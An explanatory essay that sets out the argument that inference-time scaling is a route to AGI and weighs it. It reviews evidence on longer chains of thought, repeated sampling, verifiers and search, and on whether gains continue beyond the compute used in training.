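# Inference-time scaling as a route to AGI

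## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Inference-time scaling means using more computation when running a trained AI model to get a better answer. The practice became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers. The longer o1 reasoned, the better it scored on hard mathematics problems. Some researchers and commentators concluded that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, now depended largely on buying more computation. Others thought the gains were too expensive and too narrow to support that conclusion. People on different sides of the dispute use "scaling law" and even "AGI" to mean different things, so it is hard to follow without a few definitions.

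### How a language model uses computation

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's developer builds it in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up language, facts and considerable skill. In *RL training* (RL stands for reinforcement learning), the model attempts tasks, a check decides whether each attempt succeeded, and the training procedure makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. The check may compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known answer, or use unit tests to run a program on sample inputs. The *verifier* is whatever decides whether an answer is right.

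The *chain of thought* is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Earlier models could write one if a user asked, but OpenAI applied large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) to o1's. In its announcement, OpenAI said its RL algorithm teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, and reported that o1 improved both with more RL and "with more time spent thinking". It called these "train-time compute" and "test-time compute". The first label can mislead newcomers because here it covers RL training but not pre-training.

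*Inference compute*, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to run a trained model on a task. A chain of thought ten times as long takes at least ten times the computation. A user can also run the model many times on one problem and take the most common answer, which uses computation in proportion to the number of runs.

A developer pays to train a model once, but running the model costs money every time it answers a question. Suppose training costs $100 million and the model then answers ten billion questions. Training adds one cent to the cost of each answer, and doubling the training budget would add one cent more. Doubling the inference compute doubles the running cost of every answer for as long as the model is in use. A participant in *o3*, a December 2024 discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, gave as the main reason for doubting that inference scaling would go as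 far as training had that developers cannot spread its cost over later uses. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, makes the same point about chips. The chips that trained a model can afterwards run a vast number of copies of it, but if each task takes a hundred times the inference compute, they can handle only one hundredth as many tasks.

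An important exception is that a laboratory can let a model think for a long time, keep the correct solutions, and train a new model on them. Training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger or longer-thinking one is called *distillation*, and it turns a recurring cost into a one-off cost. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting on Ryan Kidd's post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025), thought much of the purpose of a model like o1 was to solve problems that become training examples for its successor. Some of a large bill for inference compute may therefore pay for training rather than for serving customers.

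### Logarithmic axes and scaling laws

OpenAI published o1's results as two scatter plots of accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against RL training compute, and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, which means that equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced.

A hypothetical model scores 40% when it spends $1 per question and gains ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in spending, so it scores 50% at $10, 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. On a logarithmic axis these points form a straight line and progress looks steady. On an ordinary axis the curve rises steeply and then nearly flattens, because the first ten points cost an extra $9 and the last ten cost an extra $900. One participant in the *o3* thread asked whether OpenAI had chosen the axis to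 exaggerate the slope. Others replied, correctly, that researchers in this field routinely use logarithmic axes, though one was also frustrated that the compute axis had no labels. The convention is honest, but a reader who misses the scale can mistake a very expensive improvement for a cheap one.

In formulas, the imaginary model follows

score = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C*),

where *C* is the compute spent per question, *a* is the score at one unit of compute and *b* is the gain per *order of magnitude*, that is, per factor of ten. People often call a relation like this a scaling law. In the strict sense the phrase means something else, a fitted formula that links a resource to a model's error, usually a power law:

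error = *k* · *C*^(−α).

Here *C* is the training compute, and each tenfold increase in it multiplies the error by 10^(−α). If α is 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11%. The best-known examples come from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 (the "Chinchilla" paper). Both concern pre-training, where the error is the model's error in predicting the next token of text.

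The power law can continue indefinitely, with ever smaller gains, while a score that climbs in a straight line must flatten before it reaches 100%. The slope *b* depends as much on the test as on the model, so the line is steep when the test is full of problems just beyond the model's reach and flat when the problems are all far too hard for it. Next-token error is measured over broad text, whereas the o1 chart covers one competition in one subject.

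In the same thread, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why people expected inference compute to scale. They were saying that o1 and o3 had "opened up new scaling laws", but using more inference compute seemed to him to mean only spending more money and waiting longer on each prompt. One reply was that performance had risen predictably so far and people were extrapolating, as they had with pre-training. That is a scaling law in the loose sense, and it may still be very useful, but the evidence for the pre-training formulas does not carry over to it.

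### How the claim arose

For several years the standard way to improve a language model was to pre-train a bigger one on more text. Pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, according to figures Forethought cites from the research group Epoch AI. In late 2024, unnamed employees at the leading laboratories began telling the press that attempts to go well beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's large model of 2023, had brought only modest gains. A shortage of high-quality text was one suspected cause. Ord cautions that the scaling laws might still hold, and that the difficulty might be in supplying enough data and compute.

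OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, shortly before these press accounts appeared, and its successor, o3, on 20 December. At almost the same time as the o3 announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported on the delays and expense of GPT-5. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *o3, Oh My* collected o3's results and the reactions to them. On FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy and language models had found hard, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times the compute and cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

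Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, saw "every reason to believe this trajectory will continue". His colleague Jason Wei noted that o3 came three months after o1, whereas generations of pre-trained models were one or two years apart. He took this difference as a sign of how fast progress would be under "RL on chain of thought to scale inference compute". Wei's lecture slides, *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, present next-word prediction and RL on chain of thought as two successive paradigms.

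The three-month figure is weaker evidence than it looks. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI had safety-tested o1 before releasing it but announced o3 before its safety testing had begun, and estimated the true gap at four to five months. Participants in the *o3* thread argued, from rumours dating back to November 2023, that OpenAI had had a working prototype of o1 for about a year. Part of the jump from o1 to o3 also came from a willingness to spend over $1,000 on a task, and thezvi doubted that anyone could repeat that many times.

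The link to AGI was explicit in some statements and tentative in others. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In his comment on Kidd's post, Gwern took this as a sign that the o-series results had changed the mood inside the company. Ilge Akkaya, who worked on o1, was more guarded in a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. She said she had been wrong several times about the path to AGI and was glad of "a new path potentially forward". The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis later wrote that RL "could be the last paradigm needed before AGI", and went on to discuss the infrastructure needed to scale it.

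If more compute reliably produces more capability, the remaining work is to build data centres, supply them with electricity and get permission for both. Gwern, writing as an outsider, described a process in which "high-end GPUs & megawatts of electricity go in" and a smarter AI comes out some months later. (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computation.) He added that he was trying to work out what OpenAI's people believed, and that he did not himself think they were about to achieve AGI. In a commentary responding to o3, LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, urged lawmakers to treat AGI as "an inevitability" and to regulate accordingly. The strongest version of the claim, that electricity and regulation are the only serious constraints left, goes further than any of these statements. Altman, Brown and Wei expressed confidence in the method, but in the remarks quoted here they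 did not say that nothing else stood in the way.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objected within days of the o3 announcement that o1 "is not a general purpose reasoner" and works where developers can generate plenty of extra training data. thezvi disagreed with Marcus about the pace of progress but accepted much of his objection, expecting o1-type models to do best in mathematics and coding, where outputs are easiest to check automatically.

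### What would count as AGI

Whether a method leads to AGI depends on where one puts the bar, and forecasters have put it in very different places.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could answer any exam question but not carry a project through on its own would fall short, because it would not be autonomous enough. Since the definition covers only "most" work, a system could qualify and still leave a sizeable minority of jobs to people. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a separate test of $100 billion in profits, which thezvi rightly set aside as having little to do with whether o3 was AGI.

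For its June 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong forecasting records about a more demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one is enough to delay AGI under this definition.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, sets several tests for what it counts as the first general AI system. A single system must pass as human in a long conversation with judges trying to expose it, answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Most of these tests are easier than outperforming 90% of professionals across all fields. But assembling the car requires robotics, which longer chains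 of thought or better performance in mathematics would not obviously provide.

A commenter on thezvi's post thought that even a model as good at everything as o3 was at mathematics and coding would be far from AGI, because it would still lack long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, and the ability to persist at messy, open-ended work. Under a test-based definition, such a model might qualify as AGI quite soon. People who agree about every measured result can therefore still predict dates for AGI that are many years apart.

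### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument that RL training plus inference compute is a clear path to AGI needs the following.

1. Results rise regularly as a model gets more inference compute.
2. They keep rising over the whole range that AGI requires.
3. RL training keeps extending the range over which extra inference compute helps.
4. The gains reach general ability and do not stay within problems whose answers a machine can check.
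5. Someone can afford the compute.
6. Power supply, chip supply and the law allow it.

The conclusion requires all six premises to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all six being true would be about 26%. The premises are not independent (for example, stronger general ability would make buyers willing to pay more), and AGI could still arrive by another route if one of them failed. Still, someone who finds each premise plausible can easily overestimate the chance that all six are true.

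The o1 and o3 charts bear most directly on premise 1. OpenAI repeated the point when it released o3 to the public in April 2025, writing that if o3 thinks longer "its performance keeps climbing". Premise 2 concerns how far it climbs, and even enthusiasts have doubts about that. Gwern compared searching for an answer at inference time to a stimulant that raises the score immediately and then "asymptotes hard". If searching longer were enough, he noted, programmers would have solved chess in the 1960s, since a computer can examine more positions per second than a grandmaster. A player needs the judgement to search the right positions, and that has to come from a better model. On this view, the claim depends mostly on premise 3, with inference compute helping to produce the training data that makes the next model better.

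Marcus objects to premise 4. The logarithmic returns to inference compute are a problem for premise 5, and Altman called it strange that users could now get "marginally more performance for exponentially more money". On premise 6, Forethought points out that operators can spread inference across many sites much more easily than a training run, so a power shortage at any one site matters less, though this doesn't reduce total electricity demand.

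People often accompany this argument with a separate claim, that inference scaling is now the *dominant* scaling law. This claim neither implies nor requires that inference scaling can lead to AGI. It is also ambiguous, since it may mean that most recent improvement came from longer thinking, that most new compute goes to inference, or that a tenfold increase in compute improves results more at inference than anywhere else. An early estimate of the *exchange rate* between inference and pre-training compute counts against the last reading. Forethought, citing work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, reports that ten times the inference compute often improves results about as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute. If that is right, a tenfold increase in inference compute at best matches a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Inference scaling could still dominate in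 practice if laboratories had run short of ways to scale pre-training but could still let models think for much longer.

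## How results improve as a model is given more compute per task

The first premise of the argument is that results rise regularly as a model gets more inference compute. A user can apply that compute in three ways. The model can write one longer chain of thought. It can attempt the problem many times from scratch, with some rule for choosing among the answers. Or a search program can score unfinished solutions and have the model continue only the promising ones. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn against treating these as a single "budget", because they use different amounts of resources and fail in different ways. They define a scaling curve as average performance plotted against budget, which does not require the curve to rise.

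### One longer chain of thought

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem needs more computation than that, the model has to write down intermediate results for later tokens to build on. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) demonstrated the effect with 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed 3 to 16 variables and the results of several trials, and the model had to work out which two variables determined the result. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned through RL to reason at length, stayed close to 100% as the number of variables grew. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, became less accurate on the hardest logical rules even when it wrote out its steps. When it had to answer without writing steps, its accuracy quickly fell to chance or below.

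The amount the models wrote grew in proportion to the size of the puzzle, but this is not by itself evidence for premise 1. A bigger puzzle takes more text to solve, whereas inference scaling means getting a better result on the same puzzle by using more compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this distinction.

To test whether more compute improves results, researchers hold the task fixed and vary the length of the model's chain of thought. Many commercial models have an effort setting that does this. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a cruder technique, *budget forcing*, that makes the mechanism easier to see. To shorten the chain, the program inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model moves on to its answer. To lengthen it, the program suppresses that marker and appends the word "Wait", which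 encourages the model to explore further. With this technique alone, the model s1-32B scored higher on reasoning tests when it used more compute.

Newer measurements often show a large gain from switching reasoning on and much smaller gains after that. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a set of experiments on multiple-choice questions, switching reasoning on added 12.7 percentage points to GPT-5.4's score and 2.1 to Claude Sonnet 4's. Raising the token limit from 1,024 to 8,192 then added between 0.5 and 2.1 points across four model families. But with the higher limit, the models used only 590 to 1,611 tokens per question on average, so the experiment shows little about what eight times as much thinking would do.

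The first increase in compute can improve results greatly. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) concerns words such as "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on the context. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest effort. For several models the gains shrank sharply at the upper settings. Accuracy fell when effort was raised from high to max for Claude Opus 4.6, from low to high for Gemini 3 Pro, and from medium to high for Gemini 3 Flash.

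The benefit of more thinking tokens depends on how hard the questions are. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, two standard sets of mathematics problems, was already flat at 256 thinking tokens, the smallest budget tested. (The cap covers only the thinking, and a model may keep reasoning in its visible answer, so the true minimum could be higher.) On the much harder AIME, accuracy never settled, because some chains failed to reach a conclusion at any budget. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives a finer-grained curve for the AIME, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. At 500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 28.2% and s1-32B scored 24.8%. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. The test had only 60 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and the exact position of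 the peak is uncertain.

### Many separate attempts

A single chain has a weakness. If the model misreads the problem at the start, it can recover only by noticing the mistake itself. Fresh attempts avoid this. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* attempts contain at least one right answer with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, ten attempts will include a right answer about 10% of the time, a hundred attempts 63% of the time, and three hundred 95% of the time. *Coverage*, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right.

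The formula applies to a single problem, and using it with the average success rate on a whole test overestimates coverage. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in half of the test and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 25%, from which the formula predicts 94% coverage after ten attempts. Actual coverage would be about 50%, and more attempts could not raise it above 50%.

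In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of 300 real bug reports and requests from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts. For most other combinations of model and test, coverage roughly followed exp(*a* · *k*^*b*), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are fitted. The fit was looser than for the pre-training laws, and on one set of formal proofs it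 was visibly poor.

The mix of difficulties determines how fast coverage rises. Early attempts solve the easy problems, and the remaining failures come more and more from problems with a tiny *p*. If the share of problems with a success chance below *p* is proportional to *p*^β for small *p*, the failure rate after many attempts falls as a power law:

failure rate ≈ *A* · *k*^(−β).

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) derives such a law for a linear regression with a perfect verifier. It shows that more training data raises β, so the failure rate falls faster with additional attempts, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the problems. This setup is much simpler than a chatbot, but real coverage curves can have the same shape. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyzes Brown and colleagues' SWE-bench attempts and estimates β at 0.12. For a small Llama model on HumanEval, an easier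 set of programming exercises, β was 0.34. Halving the number of unsolved problems takes about 8 times as many attempts when β is 0.34 and about 320 times as many when it is 0.12.

Repeated attempts are a particularly poor remedy for tasks that are too long for a model. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five DeepSeek models on tasks of adjustable size, such as adding up a list of as many as 500 numbers. The chance of success, *p*, fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. Since one success takes about 1/*p* attempts, the number of attempts rises exponentially too, at least until *p* stops falling. When the models succeeded, the length of their answers grew only as a power of the size of the task. Working through a long task in one chain of reasoning therefore takes much less compute than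 retrying it, as long as the model can stay on track.

### Choosing among the attempts

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user needs to know which one. In some fields, this can be checked automatically. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and unit tests catch most faulty programs, so higher coverage in these fields means more usable results. But unit tests can also be faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results on the same code. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

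Where no such check exists, the simplest rule is to take the most common answer. As attempts accumulate, each answer's share of the vote approaches the model's probability of producing it, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over a few dozen attempts will nearly always pick the right one. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a vote over thousands of attempts will almost never be right, even though a single attempt is still right 30% of the time. In both cases, additional attempts soon stop changing the result.

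A verifier that makes mistakes has a different limit. Let it accept every right answer and also, wrongly, a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. An attempt is right and accepted with probability *p*, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, about half the answers it accepts are right. With a hundred attempts, the verifier accepts at least one answer 87% of the time, and a user who takes an accepted answer gets a right one about 44% of the time, compared with 63% if the verifier were perfect. With more attempts, the verifier almost always accepts something, but the user's chance of getting a right answer rises only towards 50%. A better verifier helps much more. If it accepts only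 0.1% of wrong answers, that limit rises to 91%. Voting among the accepted answers can also beat the limit, provided the verifier's mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers and not concentrated on one.

In 2024, models produced correct answers far more often than the available methods could select them. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 82.9% to 98.4%. When voting or a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers) selected the final answer, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The researchers also read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K, a simpler test, and judged over 90% of them sound, so a better verifier would have had sound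 reasoning to detect.

Newer models have narrowed the gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, and the accuracy of the selected answer, but they have not closed it. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 configurations of open-weight reasoning models 80 times on each of 120 competition problems. Median coverage rose from 56.5% with one attempt to 82.1% with 80. The configuration with the best single-attempt score, a Qwen3 model, got 75.6% of problems right on one attempt. With 80 attempts, its coverage was 91.7%, but voting reached only 78.3% accuracy. Choosing the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average lowered accuracy from 75.6% with one attempt to 65.8% with 80. This rule favours answers that the probability measure overrates, and a larger pool contains more of them.

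On 186 newer problems, Hariri and colleagues had another language model grade each attempt without seeing the correct answer. The share of problems where its chosen attempt was correct was 8 to 16 percentage points below coverage, the share where at least one attempt was correct. With longer reasoning chains, the open model gpt-oss-20b's accuracy after selection rose from 58.1% at low effort to 75.8% at medium and 81.7% at high, so the first increase in effort added about three times as many points as the second.

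Coverage can overstate a model's ability on multiple-choice tests, because repeated attempts can pick the right letter by luck. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, gpt-oss at high effort averaged 45.0% per attempt and reached 81.9% coverage over 80 attempts.

Selecting the best attempt is also hard when the output isn't a single answer. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. Running GPT-5.6 Terra three times and merging the results changed the average score by −0.2 points with one method and +0.5 with another, at three times the cost. Picking the best run with the help of the reference answer added 4.5 points, so the runs included better outputs, but the model could not identify them on its own. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also concludes from the wider literature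 that extra compute works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them.

### Search over partial solutions

Voting and verification begin only when the attempts are complete, so a model may generate thousands of tokens for a solution that went wrong in its second line. A search program scores solutions while they are still unfinished, has the model extend the best ones and drops the others. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number at each step. *Monte Carlo tree search*, best known from programs that play Go, also occasionally returns to branches it has seldom explored.

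The ideal score for an unfinished solution is the chance that the model will reach a right answer from there. The program can estimate this by having the model finish the solution several times and checking how often it succeeds, but this takes a lot of compute. Alternatively, developers can train a *process reward model*, which scores each step directly. The program uses the scores to decide where to direct its compute. If bad scores lead it to drop every path to the right answer, more compute on the remaining paths cannot recover that answer. Hariri and colleagues note that dropping a partial solution is safe only if a check can prove that it leads nowhere, and learned scores generally offer no such proof.

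Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, made an early comparison of ways to use inference compute, testing Google's PaLM 2-S* on the MATH problems. They compared search guided by a process reward model with best-of-N, which generates N complete answers and takes the one a verifier scores highest. They also fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers in sequence. Revision tended to work better on easier questions, where the first answer was nearly right, while harder ones needed separate attempts or search. Choosing the method according to difficulty matched the results of best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute. That figure somewhat overstates the saving, because it leaves out the compute for the 2,048 attempts per question used to judge difficulty. Their first process reward model, trained on human ratings of GPT-4's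 work, had flaws that even best-of-N could exploit.

None of the methods helped much on the hardest questions. Snell and colleagues concluded that more pre-training would help more with these, and their conclusion became a large part of the debate over which kind of scaling matters most.

### From 20% to 80% for a hundred times the compute

These methods differ mathematically, but many of the published curves look alike. Toby Ord compared several in October 2025 and reported that a hundredfold increase in inference compute often raises a score from about 20% to about 80%. He saw this pattern in OpenAI's original o1 chart, in Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME, and in the scores of several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

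This is an average of 30 points per factor of ten. Ord takes the straight part of the chart to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. The usual formula for such a curve, the *logistic*, is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 80% means 4 to 1, so the hundredfold increase multiplies the odds by 16. On a logistic curve, each factor of ten in compute multiplies the odds by the same amount, in this case 4:

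odds at compute *C* = odds at compute *C*₀ × 4^(log₁₀(*C*/*C*₀)).

| Score | Odds of success | Compute needed, relative to a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 4 | 100 |
| 90% | 9 | about 400 |
| 95% | 19 | about 1,300 |
| 99% | 99 | about 21,000 |

Going from 80% to 99% therefore takes about 200 times more compute, on top of the hundredfold increase already made. A score of 80% may be enough for an exam, but for work in which errors have serious consequences, most of the required compute has yet to be added.

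This pattern is a rule of thumb. Ord notes that some combinations of model, method and test level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. How quickly scores rise depends a lot on the mix of difficulties in the test. If every problem were equally hard and the verifier perfect, a model that scored 20% on one attempt would need only about 7 attempts to reach 80% and 21 to reach 99%. With the exponent of 0.12 measured for repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100,000 times the compute. On HumanEval, with its exponent of 0.34, it would take about 60 times the compute, which is close to Ord's pattern. But going from 80% to 99% on HumanEval would take several thousand times more, while the logistic curve predicts 200.

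The starting score also has to be above zero, because multiplying odds of zero by 4 still gives zero, as happened with the Pythia models on CodeContests. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), all the models tested failed to solve most of the hardest logic puzzles, even with large token budgets. Kimi K2 used the most tokens, while GPT-5 was more accurate with fewer. Those models are from 2025, and stronger ones may since have solved harder puzzles, but for any model there will be some level of difficulty above which extra compute doesn't help. Wrongly marked questions can keep a score from reaching 100%. Publication bias probably also explains part of the pattern, since few people would publish a chart that shows no improvement.

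Finally, raising a model's effort setting may add little compute. On *InfoOrgBench*, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 1.0 point lower at high effort than at its usual setting (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7), while using only 12% more tokens. Ord's pattern would predict a gain of less than two points from that increase, so the result is disappointing but is weak evidence about what ten times the compute would do.

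### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning sometimes makes a model less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks designed to produce this effect. One type of question mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. Its chains of thought show it repeatedly returning to the irrelevant material, apparently trying to use everything in the question.

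Not every model got worse with longer thinking. When asked to think harder, OpenAI's o3 performed about the same on the version with probabilities and improved on the Python version. Ordinary arithmetic tests also showed no decline. Gema and colleagues had to design new tasks to find one, so their results show that longer thinking can hurt performance, but not how often it does.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked models for more or less reasoning, and they also sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter with the longer ones. Their most striking result, a fall from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 with five distractions, appeared only in the second set-up, where long answers may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) recounts an earlier hypothesis that a model which starts on the right path finishes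 quickly, while one that starts badly writes at length as it tries to recover. The results for o3-mini on logic-grid puzzles fit this hypothesis, since the model did better when asked for more reasoning, yet its longer sampled answers were worse than its shorter ones.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the five-answer method on more realistic tasks, and the same caution applies to its results. Without distracting material, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks, one of which simulates retail customer service, and less accurate on two others. When misleading passages were added to the input, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model.

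Interrupting a single chain avoids this problem because it compares a model with itself at different points in the same line of thought. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly probed six reasoning models for their answers before they had finished thinking. By the end of the chain, average accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. A user could not recover all of that loss, because nobody knows in advance where the peak will be, and the highest of several noisy measurements is usually a little too high. Most late steps had no effect, but among those that did, harmful changes became relatively more common. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes compute, from harmful overthinking, in which the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

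*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation, in an idealised mathematical setting, for why longer reasoning can stop helping. Each reasoning step applies a learned rule to refine the previous result. If training has left a systematic error in the rule, the first steps still bring the result closer to the truth, but repetition amplifies the error, and beyond a certain depth further steps make the result worse. Better pre-training increases that depth, and above a critical level of quality the limit disappears. If real models behave similarly, how long a chain of thought remains useful depends on how well the model was trained.

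## Whether the improvement continues beyond the compute used in training

Premise 2 is that results keep rising over the whole range of compute that AGI requires. Much professional work takes a person weeks or months. RL training needs many attempts, so making each one that long would be too expensive. To do such work by thinking longer, a model will probably have to use more compute on one task than it used on almost any task in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay by James Tillman published by Forethought, discusses whether models can make good use of that much compute.

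### Scaling up to the training limit and past it

Tillman mainly considers methods that a model learns in training, such as writing a long chain of thought or dividing work among many copies of itself. Suppose the longest chain of thought in a model's RL training had 100,000 tokens. The model might improve with more tokens only up to that length, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or even a billion. Tillman calls the second kind of inference scaling *compute extrapolation*.

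The longest attempt in training is a poor reference point because it may be an outlier. In Tillman's example, every training task uses 10¹⁷ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic) except one, which uses 10²¹. The model would learn little from that single task. He therefore sets the limit, *N*, so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use at most *N* FLOPs each. A method shows compute extrapolation if performance keeps rising when the model spends more than *N* on a task. The exact percentage matters little to him, as long as nearly all the learning happens below *N*. The definition works as intended only for a large training run. The outlier in his example uses as much compute as 10,000 ordinary tasks, so it falls below 1% of the total only if there are at least about a million ordinary tasks.

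He proposes two measures. The *ceiling* is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The *slope* compares the improvement beyond *N* with what the earlier curve would have predicted. If *f* is a curve fitted to the scores below *N*, the slope at a larger amount of compute *C* is the number *p* for which

actual score at *C* = *f*(*N*) + *p* · [*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*)].

A hypothetical model with *N* equal to 100,000 tokens scores 30% at 10,000 tokens and 50% at 100,000, a gain of 20 points per factor of ten. The fitted line predicts 70% at a million tokens. If the model scores 60% there, it has made half the predicted gain, so *p* is 0.5. If its score reaches 62% at two million tokens and never rises again, its ceiling is 20, because two million is 20 times *N*. A *p* of 1 would mean only that the old trend continues, with each further 20-point gain taking ten times as many tokens.

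Tillman expects that in many cases there will be no absolute ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times *N*, though he thinks the slope would probably fall as compute moves far beyond *N*. He sees good evidence that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not extrapolate, and he thinks the laboratories first succeeded at this in the twelve months before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some fields. He expects high ceilings where a model can easily recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or computer security.

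Outsiders can't easily check this history, because laboratories don't publish how much compute each training task used. The AIME curve for DeepSeek-R1-32B, which peaked at 12,000 thinking tokens, fits Tillman's account of the early models, but it could also have peaked there because the problems didn't require more thinking. A recent curve that rises to 100 million tokens looks like compute extrapolation, but it wouldn't be if the model had trained on many tasks that used that many tokens.

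### Working past the limits of one chain of thought

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and a single chain of thought has to end when the window is full. In one form of *context management*, the program that runs the model has it write a summary of its progress, saves important results in files, and continues the work in a new window containing the task and the summary. Each window may be no longer than those in training even when the whole job is a hundred times longer, which gives some reason to expect the model's skills to carry over.

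Several agents can also share the work. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, and see the results.) A lead agent hands parts of the task to subagents, each with its own context window, and receives short reports from them. The agent in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) has persistent memory, a to-do list, the ability to delegate to subagents, and a tool that reports how much time and how many tokens it has left. Tillman expects better context management and larger teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope.

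These techniques introduce new ways to fail. A summary may leave out the reason an approach didn't work, so the agent tries it again the next day. A subagent may report a false result, which the others then treat as fact. If the agent cannot tell whether it is getting closer to a solution, it may spend most of a large budget developing a bad idea.

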